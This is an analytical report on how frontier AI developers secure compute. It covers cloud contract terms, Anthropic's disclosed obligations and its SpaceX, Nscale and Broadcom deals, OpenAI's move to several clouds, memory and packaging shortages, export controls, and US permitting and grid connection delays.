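A developer that cannot finance a data centre, or cannot wait two years for one, can sign a contract for cloud access, which is the right to use computing capacity that another company has built. The owner chooses the site and the chips, keeps them when the contract ends and can then rent them to another customer, while the developer gets only what the contract promises. For a company training frontier models, the most important terms are who pays when the chips sit idle and who can end the contract early.

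### Types of contract

On-demand rental requires the least commitment. A customer rents chips by the hour and can stop at any time, so the provider bears the cost of idle machines and charges a higher hourly price to cover it. The provider usually does not promise that chips will be available. On-demand rental suits a small experiment, but a developer that needs 100,000 accelerators for three months cannot rely on it.

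With reserved capacity, the provider sets aside a block of chips for one customer for a fixed period of weeks or years. The customer pays for the whole period, and the provider takes the risk that nobody wants the chips afterwards. Either side can leave early only on terms written into the contract. Anthropic's agreement with the neocloud Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion and running into 2033, is close to this type. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic pays only for delivered capacity that it has accepted, and can leave if Nscale misses its delivery or availability targets.

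Under a take-or-pay commitment, the customer owes a fixed minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If the minimum is $16 billion and the customer uses only $12 billion worth, it also pays the remaining $4 billion, known as a true-up. The customer therefore carries the risk of idle capacity up to the minimum, and the provider can build and borrow against income that does not depend on the customer's usage.

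Under an equipment lease, the customer rents the machines themselves instead of a service that runs on them. It pays even when they are idle and has to arrange a building, electricity and staff. The owner takes the risk that the hardware will be worth little when the lease ends. Neither party can cancel Anthropic's five-year TPU leases unless the other defaults, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In a $63 billion deal in October 2026, Broadcom gave lenders another backstop, this time covering any gap between the hardware's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

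A cloud company may also buy shares in the developer that rents from it. If the developer orders too much capacity and fails, the cloud company loses money on its stake, so it bears part of a risk that the contract alone would leave with the customer. Letting the rental lapse would not end its exposure to the developer. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap. The shares carry no votes, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026), so the two companies influence Anthropic mainly through their contracts. Anthropic also planned to sell $26 billion of shares to business partners, including Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, alongside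 its public offering in November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's prospectus, amended on 10 November 2026, is an unusually detailed public record of cloud contracts. It reports $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the dates, which can be used to calculate a rough yearly average.

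| Period | Obligations, US$ billion | Average per year, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About 381 | About 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | About 449 | About 30 |

The first year's payments slightly exceed Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion a year. Payments over the following three years average about 70% more than that revenue, so sales would have to grow by about 70% just to cover them, with nothing left for staff or other expenses. Revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of such growth would be enough. However, the company told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time".

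Anthropic has committed to pay its suppliers far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. It has started offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, which shifts some of its take-or-pay risk to them.

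The $900.9 billion total could be too high or too low. It probably still excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under contracts with no fixed price that National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found outside the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November filing. Most of these payments are probably for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. However, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or on contracts that a party could end. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of this by September 2027, so it can do little about the first year's bill, but much of what it owes later may never fall due.

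Anthropic's firmest commitments are to the three large cloud providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts their combined contract minimums at $276.2 billion, or roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. That annual amount is about half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. The table compares these commitments with those to four other suppliers, whose terms Tom's Hardware compiled from the October filing.

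| Supplier | Amount, US$ billion | Lasts until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | Mid-2033 | After an uncorrected breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
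| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About 161.2 | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to 44.6 | 2033 | After missed targets or an uncorrected breach |
| Lambda | About 41.3 | 2034 | After missed delivery dates or an uncorrected breach; either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda does not secure its site in time |

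The amounts mix minimums, estimates and upper limits, so adding them up would not give a meaningful total. SpaceX's contract has the most lenient exit terms and is also one of the largest.

### Why short-term compute became expensive

Anthropic has to order compute before it knows its demand. According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. Ordering for this low case protects Anthropic from bankruptcy if demand is weak, but when demand is strong, the company runs short and has to look for more compute at short notice.

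In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its compute bill rose 77% from the previous quarter while revenue rose 47%, so compute went from 48% to 58% of revenue. At the earlier ratio, the bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. The company did not say how much of the increase came from higher prices and how much from using more compute.

Anthropic competes for compute with companies that have "significantly greater financial resources than us", according to its prospectus as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Even Microsoft rents some of its GPUs from other companies. Anthropic expects the shortage to last, with future demand for advanced AI "limited principally by the availability of compute". It has an incentive to say this because it sells products that need a lot of compute, but it has also backed the forecast with its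 contracts.

Anthropic's cautious ordering thus cost it money in a quarter of strong demand, though the same caution would save money in a slump. A developer with less cash could not have paid the short-term price and would have had to turn customers away or delay research.

### OpenAI's move from one cloud to several

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. Unlike take-or-pay, which sets how much a customer must pay for, exclusivity restricts where it can buy. The arrangement gave a small laboratory access to one of the world's largest clouds, but OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build capacity.

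The companies loosened the arrangement in publicly announced stages. In January 2025 they replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. If OpenAI wanted another data centre, it could go to a competitor such as Oracle only after Microsoft declined to provide it.

Microsoft gave up this right in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised itself as a public benefit corporation. OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft kept a stake of roughly 27%. The following week OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon.

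In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained its primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products would normally reach Azure first.

OpenAI gained the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere but committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, its existing supplier. That is about twice what Anthropic has committed to Google, its largest cloud supplier by minimum spending. Microsoft no longer had to meet all of OpenAI's computing needs or decide whether rival clouds could, and it kept its revenue from OpenAI and its shares in the company.

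Anthropic also uses several clouds, and its commitments suggest that titles such as "primary" partner reveal little about the size of a commitment. In April 2026 it named Amazon as the main provider for training its models and running its most important work, yet it has promised Google a larger minimum sum over fewer years.

### Renting from a competitor: the Colossus deal

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX tests how secure rented computing capacity is. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II while giving Anthropic access to capacity across Colossus and Colossus II. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026), but either party could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

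Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, publicly played down the three-year term. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes him describing the deal as a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said SpaceX might need the compute back. SpaceX then amended its prospectus to state that neither side could give notice of cancellation during the first three months. Adding the 90-day notice period gives roughly the 180 days Musk mentioned.

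By October 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX had enlarged the arrangement several times, to as much as $120.5 billion. The rent is about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which Anthropic expected in December. The initial periods of the two agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either side can give 90 days' notice. If either company gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the last of the capacity by the end of May. Even at the full rent from December until then, it would pay less than $19 billion, under a sixth of the $120.5 billion maximum.

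Ninety days' notice is long enough to complete a training run as long as the one in Epoch AI's one-gigawatt example, but much too short to replace a cluster. Anthropic buys long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so replacements ordered on the day it received notice would arrive nine to 15 months after it lost the old chips. In the meantime, it would have to use the expensive short-term market or do without. The Colossus deal therefore doesn't give Anthropic the secure access to compute that a multi-year plan needs.

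Both companies have the same right to leave the contract, but the value of that right depends on the supply of chips. During a shortage, SpaceX can use the chips for Grok or find another customer, while Anthropic has few alternatives. During a glut, Anthropic can leave, and SpaceX has to pay for idle machines. Losing Anthropic would already hurt SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

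Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up its Colossus capacity first, because it costs the most per month and is the easiest to exit. The timing is difficult because either side can give notice from early 2027, while some of the capacity that might replace Colossus is under conditional contracts, and Anthropic expects almost all payments under those contracts to fall after September of that year.

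### Could a supplier hold back a rival?

A cloud provider that takes back rented chips because it needs them is making an ordinary business decision, but if it does so to weaken a competitor, it is engaging in foreclosure, the economists' term for a supplier denying or delaying an input to a rival. The provider rarely has to refuse openly. It can deliver late, keep the newest chips for its own researchers or raise the price at renewal. In a shortage, outsiders would struggle to distinguish any of these from normal rationing.

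Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own compute needs first. It also told them, in passages that Forlini quotes, that the three could "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements, which "could inform their competitive strategies". The cloud companies could also hurt Anthropic's sales. Customers who buy Claude through their cloud accounts provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, and Hindustan Times reports that the cloud companies could favour their own models.

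A risk warning is not evidence of foreclosure, and all three companies signed or enlarged compute contracts with Anthropic between November 2025 and October 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to deny it chips. Their shareholdings would also make such a plan expensive. Amazon valued its Anthropic investment at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to Cape Fear Advisors, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic will pay it over ten years. If Amazon delayed capacity and the value of its investment fell by a tenth, it would lose about $24 billion on paper, more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments. The delay would be worthwhile only if Amazon's own models gained more than that.

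US Federal Trade Commission staff expressed more concern about these shareholdings in a January 2025 report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Using information the agency had required the companies to provide, the staff found that the cloud companies had obtained large equity stakes and revenue-sharing rights, and in some cases also consultation rights, some control, or exclusivity. The contracts required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The investors also gained access to sensitive technical and business information.

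In the report, the staff listed effects that regulators should watch for, but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Such partnerships might raise the cost of switching to another cloud, give the cloud companies information that their competitors lack, and make it harder for developers outside the partnerships to obtain compute and engineers. If a cloud company has promised most of its new chips to one large tenant for seven years, a newcomer may find nothing to rent, even though nobody intended to exclude it. A supplier with a stake in Anthropic has a reason to treat Anthropic well, but the stake gives it no reason to help Anthropic's smaller competitors.

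Events since January 2025 have weakened some of the staff's concerns and strengthened others. OpenAI is no longer tied to a single cloud. But switching providers has become more expensive for Anthropic, whose minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

### Several suppliers and several kinds of chip

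A developer that uses several clouds can respond to foreclosure by moving work away from a supplier that treats it badly. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. According to Forlini, the software that assigns work to these chips took "years of significant investment to build". Rolfes, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks this spread gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller laboratory has.

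A developer has the most bargaining power before it signs. Google and Amazon both want a customer that will fill their chips for years, and Anthropic can compare their offers. After signing, it owes each of them a minimum payment, so moving work from Google to Amazon does not reduce its Google bill. Anthropic also told investors that moving workloads would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its use of compute less efficient. Using several suppliers works best for a developer that is growing quickly, because it can direct new spending to whichever supplier treats it well. A small developer can hardly do this, because it cannot afford to adapt its software to four families of chips or offer any cloud an attractive minimum.

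Smaller suppliers are less likely than Google or Amazon to hold Anthropic back, but more likely to fail to build the capacity they have promised. Nscale and Lambda do not compete with Anthropic to build frontier models, and they need its business badly. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's yearly payments to Nscale would be about 23 times Nscale's current revenue, whereas its payments to Google are about 4% of Alphabet's revenue. Nscale therefore has a strong reason to deliver, but it has not yet raised all the money, and its contract obliges it only to make its "best efforts" to do so. Anthropic added a warning to its November filing that if suppliers lose their funding, contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Google and Amazon can pay for their data centres, but they compete with Anthropic.

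Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with neoclouds to sell capacity. But if he is right, Anthropic may need Colossus for longer than it would like.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic leases dedicated sites through its Anthropic Direct programme. Its partners arrange the land and power and run the data centres. Anthropic began signing these agreements around the end of September 2026 and expects them to make up a growing share of its compute investment. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, excluding interest. This sum may overlap with the Broadcom leases, since Anthropic Direct also relies on leased chips.

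Anthropic wants to depend less on competitors and to replace the expensive short-term compute of 2026 with cheaper capacity on long contracts. It says it will "backfill" this compute as its dedicated sites open.

The programme also lets Anthropic reserve a building and its power supply early, because these take longest to arrange, and order chips only when its needs "are more certain". Servers and networking make up nearly two thirds of the cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, so a developer that commits to the site first can decide on most of the spending later. It can also choose newer chips than it could have ordered two years earlier.

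In exchange, Anthropic takes on more of the risk of idle capacity. If it stops using part of Google's cloud when a contract ends, Google can offer the chips to thousands of other customers. An AI developer with a half-empty leased data centre has to keep paying or find a tenant itself. Anthropic must also coordinate property developers, utilities, chip suppliers and lenders, which a cloud company would otherwise do for it.

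Competitors remain in the supply chain under Anthropic Direct. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, so it can still influence when the next generation arrives and who gets it.

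## Securing chips, memory and equipment

A developer that leases its own sites still depends on chip suppliers, and in 2026 manufacturers could not make enough chips to meet demand. Developers therefore need to secure delivery dates as well as the money to pay for hardware. In late 2025 some large cloud companies agreed to pay up to 50% more than in the previous quarter for DRAM, the standard working memory in servers. Even so, they could expect at best 70% of their orders on time, according to CNews' *Крупные производители микросхем заставляют облачных и GPU-гигантов перейти на долгосрочные контракты* (2026).

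Easy financing makes this problem worse. When lenders fund several developers at once, as they did in 2026, more buyers can pay for the same chips, and a place in the queue becomes more valuable.

### From design to finished server

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the accelerators that American developers use, but they have no chip factories of their own. They send their plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For leading accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that calculate. Fabrication takes months, so designers give TSMC forecasts and commit to buying wafers long before they have sold the finished chips.

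Each logic die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked in layers to deliver data quickly. Only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it in quantity, and the chip designer negotiates with them separately. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. The package sits on a substrate, a small circuit board from companies such as Ibiden, Kinsus and Unimicron. Packaging specialists such as Amkor and SPIL add capacity at this stage.

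Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the packaged chips into servers and racks. A cloud company or AI developer orders from the chip designer or a server maker, and its delivery date depends on the wafers, memory and packaging that the designer has reserved.

Packaging limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers bought nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS capacity, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck during 2025. Logic wafers were a milder problem because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. They had few other buyers to outbid for HBM, which is made almost entirely for AI. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become scarcer as newer chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to the 3-nanometre process.

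### Why memory is scarce

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The range for the 2025 share is 60% to 67% if only the memory price is uncertain, and 54% to 73% if the errors in every component's cost all push the share in the same direction. The four designers' spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Newer chips also carry more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200.

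Higher prices do little to shorten the queue. If memory prices rose by half, component costs would rise by about 32%. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, and absorbing the whole increase would take at most eight of those cents. The largest buyers can afford such increases, and a price high enough to deter them would deter almost everyone else first.

Samsung's memory chief, quoted by 董, said in July 2026 that a new plant needs more than three years to start production, so he expected little additional supply before 2028. SK hynix (2026) told investors in October that demand would exceed supply through 2030. Technical changes also slow output. Samsung's next generations of HBM have larger chips and need more wiring steps, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

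The manufacturers have sold most of what they can make in the meantime. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and still receives requests for more. SK hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, in a call reported by Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), but that includes orders still under discussion. Signed long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so much of the rest depends on customers who have not yet made long-term commitments.

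Memory makers benefit when customers believe in a shortage, but customers' behaviour also suggests that there is one. Some have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines for them. Others are considering HBM with fewer layers than they had planned. SK hynix said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026). That ratio probably overstates real demand, since a buyer who expects to receive half of an order has a reason to ask for double.

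### How suppliers decide who gets what

Allocation is a supplier's decision about which customers receive a scarce product, and when. Customers first forecast how much they will want, and the supplier judges which forecasts to believe. SK hynix says it also reviews customers' "financial health, funding capabilities and the readiness of key supply chains" before it decides how much to invest. A developer that cannot show how it will pay for its data centre may therefore miss out on supply before anyone discusses price.

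Multi-year agreements then make these forecasts binding. Memory buyers used to renegotiate every quarter or every year. CNews reported in April 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix were moving large customers to contracts of three to five years, some with a minimum price. By October SK hynix had signed 14 large customers, up from 10 a quarter earlier, usually for five years. Its prices follow the market within a range agreed with each customer. If the range is $400 to $600 for one memory stack, the buyer pays $600 when the market price rises to $700 and $400 when it falls to $300. The buyer gets supply and a cap on the price, and in return carries some of the risk of an AI slump.

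Suppliers also ask for deposits, because a customer that has paid one is less likely to exaggerate its needs or walk away. Samsung plans to commit 60% to 70% of its memory capacity to multi-year contracts, and said in July that about a quarter of these contracts included prepayments. Smaller buyers of ordinary DRAM and flash storage have begun to prepay too, a practice once associated mainly with companies such as Nvidia.

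Access to memory depends on timing as well as money. Memory makers had already finished much of their negotiating over 2027 capacity by early August 2026, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). A company that raised money that autumn would have missed the main round of talks.

Buyers who ordered finished chips early also benefit. Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour the prices on existing orders, and plans new prices for its next financial year. It expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, partly because of those orders.

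### Nvidia as buyer and backer

Nvidia supplies developers and is also one of the largest customers of the companies that make memory, wafers and packaging. Its commitments to those suppliers grew almost eightfold in a year. The first two figures in the table come from Fortune (2026), and the other three come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

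| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments, US$ billion |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50.3 |
| January 2026 | 95.2 |
| April 2026 | 119 |
| July 2026 | 279 |
| October 2026 | 390 |

Nvidia attributed the latest jump mainly to multi-year memory contracts. It expects to pay $69 billion of the $390 billion by late January 2027 and $203 billion over the following 12 months. Alphabet has larger purchase commitments, at $924 billion, but Nvidia's cover fewer kinds of goods, so they take up much more of each supplier's capacity.

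Nvidia also helps pay for its suppliers' expansion. It has agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor, including prepayments, for packaging plants in Arizona and South Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Expands Partnerships to Boost AI Infrastructure Production*. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) describes multibillion-dollar funding for SPIL, whose extra capacity should be ready by mid-2029. Kinsus plans to increase its substrate capacity for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028. SPIL and Kinsus will reserve this new capacity for Nvidia, so it will do little to ease the shortage for rival chip designers.

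These commitments can lead to large losses if sales disappear. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips, which it had made for China, after the US government restricted their export. The charge covered unsold stock, as well as components Nvidia had already promised to buy.

Nvidia also supports its customers financially. NVIDIA (2026) reported investing $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds between February and April 2026, and said that some recipients develop AI models and may use its products through the cloud. It has signed $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds. Under these agreements, it sells them hardware and receives a share of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

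The largest commitment is for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of the project's obligations, which cover about 4.25 gigawatts in nine buildings, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect only when a building is ready for use. Nvidia's maximum exposure is $105 billion, less than half the $250 billion the two companies reportedly discussed. In return, the buildings will house only Nvidia equipment, with some exceptions.

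Nvidia does not publish how it allocates chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies it backs also receive chips sooner. It has a reason to supply them promptly, because it would have to pay some of OpenAI's rent if the campus failed. A developer without Nvidia's backing has to compete for the same chips with cash and contracts alone.

### Turbines and transformers

Chips can also arrive at a site that has no way to power them. A large data centre needs transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level its equipment can use. Some developers install gas turbines to generate their own electricity while they wait for a grid connection.

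In 2025 American buyers waited about two and a half years on average for a large power transformer. A company that ordered one of the biggest gas turbines late that year could expect delivery around 2029 or 2030. Three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of these turbines. These companies ration production slots much as memory makers ration HBM, and GE Vernova charges a fee to reserve one. Smaller turbines and gas engines usually arrive sooner but tend to cost more to run.

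Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that land, power and building shells were "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE. A developer that buys computing capacity only 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, therefore depends on someone else having ordered the electrical equipment at least a year earlier.

### Export controls as allocation by governments

Governments also decide who receives scarce chips. American companies need a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell advanced accelerators to customers in China. Since February 2026 the department has licensed small shipments of Nvidia's H200 to named Chinese customers. The H200 is two generations older than the company's Rubin chips. Each H200 must pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25% import tariff there.

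By late April Nvidia had earned nothing from these licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in. It had shipped no data centre chips of the H200's generation to China that quarter, compared with $4.6 billion worth a year earlier. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 still excludes sales of data centre computing chips to China. Nvidia could still make a few shipments, but it evidently does not expect large sales to resume soon.

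Controls on memory affect China's own chipmakers as well. Samsung shipped an estimated seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed most of that market. Chinese accelerator designers such as Huawei have since had to rely largely on stockpiles and domestic memory, and China's best factories make logic chips that are less advanced than TSMC's. The rules also changed who got the world's supply, and by the second half of 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all the HBM produced.

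Chinese companies can still buy other components. In October 2026 Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were reportedly seeking long-term contracts for ordinary server memory from Samsung and SK hynix, some running until 2035. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A Chinese developer can therefore assemble a lot of computing power from older chips, domestic chips and rented capacity, but it cannot simply outbid American customers for the newest accelerators.

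### Governments as buyers

Procurement more often means governments buying goods and services. When a government buys from an AI developer, it can use its purchases to influence which uses the developer allows. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The two fell out in early 2026 because the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

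In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington left a separate designation in force while it considered the case, so the department could still keep Anthropic out of its contracts.

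The contract's full value was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a greater threat, because it could also discourage defence contractors from using Claude. Anthropic still raised money and ordered chips that year after losing the government as a customer, so the dispute is poor evidence that a frontier developer needs government contracts. It does show that a government can damage a developer's business without controlling any of its inputs.

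### Could a newcomer buy a delivery slot for 2027?

Suppose a new company has $38 billion in cash in December 2026, enough to build a one-gigawatt data centre by Epoch AI's estimate, and wants the newest accelerators delivered in 2027. Its order would be small beside Nvidia's total sales. Nvidia is on course for about $424 billion in revenue in the year to January 2027 and expects growth of about 75% the following year, which implies roughly $740 billion. The new company's servers and networking would cost about $24 billion, or 3% of that.

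Nvidia could therefore serve the newcomer, but demand already exceeds its supply, so it would probably have to delay another customer. Its recent sales suggest that it does allocate chips to companies other than the largest clouds. Customers other than hyperscalers bought $47.5 billion of its data centre products in the quarter to October 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while sales to hyperscalers rose 71%. However, many of the non-hyperscaler customers are neoclouds that rent their chips to established developers, and Nvidia backs some of them financially. The growth shows that a company need not be a hyperscaler to obtain chips, but it is weaker evidence that a newcomer with no track record could obtain them.

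A newcomer that designed its own chip would have much worse prospects. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027, and SK hynix has finished negotiating next year's volumes and prices. In October, Samsung was still discussing multi-year contracts with ten more large customers, but said it had little spare capacity. If a newcomer offered a large prepayment and accepted a minimum price for five years, as established customers do, it might get memory later in the decade, when new factories open. It probably wouldn't get any in 2027 unless another customer gave up its share.

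The newcomer would have more to offer Nvidia if it were flexible. SiliconANGLE advises companies to write fallback options into their contracts, such as a different region or Blackwell chips instead of the newer Vera Rubin. The newcomer could also accept smaller deliveries spread over the year. These terms would make a 2027 delivery more likely, although the newcomer might then have slower chips than its rivals at the frontier.

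A newcomer could also rent computing power from a company that already has a slot. Anthropic's short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 show that large amounts are still available at short notice, at a high price. A newcomer with ample cash can probably get substantial compute this way in 2027, but it would be bidding against Anthropic. If it bought chips instead, it would need space in someone else's building, because a large transformer for its own building, ordered in December 2026, would arrive around mid-2029 if the wait matched the 2025 average.

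## Permits and grid connections

A developer that owns chips and transformers still needs permission to build, a connection agreement and live power before it can use them. Permission comes from the city or county that controls land use and from the state agency that controls pollution. In a connection agreement, the utility promises to supply a given amount of electricity, usually in return for payments towards new lines and substations. Power flows only after the utility has built those lines, the developer has finished the building and the grid operator has agreed to switch the site on, so a developer can hold every permit and still not know when it will get electricity.

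In 2026 Texas paused both permits and grid approvals for data centres, and the public confused the two. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres waiting to join the state's main grid, and its operator, ERCOT, paused approvals to switch on sites of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed issuing permits, including air permits, on 16 November, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause. A widely shared story nevertheless claimed that the freeze was over.

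### The steps at a US site

Developers choose a region mainly for its power supply, because data travels fast enough for most AI work to run almost anywhere. Epoch AI finds that many of the largest planned American sites are in the Midwest and the South, where natural gas is plentiful and regulation tends to be lighter.

The developer then needs land that local officials have zoned for industry. Rezoning usually involves public hearings, where opponents can stop a project. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents filled the meetings about a $900 million data centre until the developer withdrew its zoning request, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*. Buying an industrial building avoids rezoning. xAI put its first Colossus cluster in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, which already had the right zoning, loading bays and a floor designed for manufacturing.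 Ambition Capital, in *The Race for the Warm Shell*, estimates that groundwork and the building's shell take up most of the first year of an ordinary project. xAI skipped this work, which helps to explain why it finished so quickly.

Air permits mostly concern generators. Title V of the federal Clean Air Act sets demanding requirements for sites that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that diesel generators for a gigawatt-scale site could reach that threshold within hours, so developers use diesel only as a backup. A developer that wants to run a site mainly on gas turbines needs a permit for them, normally from a state agency. The Act allows up to a year to decide on a permit for a major new source of pollution.

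Meanwhile, the utility or grid operator studies whether its lines, substations and power plants can serve the new load. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC, now does three full studies in sequence. It wants to replace them with a single 12-month process that would be "twice as fast", according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). This implies that the current process takes about two years.

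Speculative requests lengthen the queue. Customers have asked ERCOT to connect 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. Developers can ask for power in several places and build in only one. A 2025 Texas law makes them disclose duplicate requests and prove that they control a site. In September, ERCOT placed 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373 others from its first group study.

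Data center construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Sightline Climate, a data company cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Work inside continues after the roof is on, and Epoch AI assumes that installing racks and networking takes 150 days. The builders of Stargate Abilene planned to power it with on-site gas turbines at first and connect to the grid later.

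### Build times and connection waits

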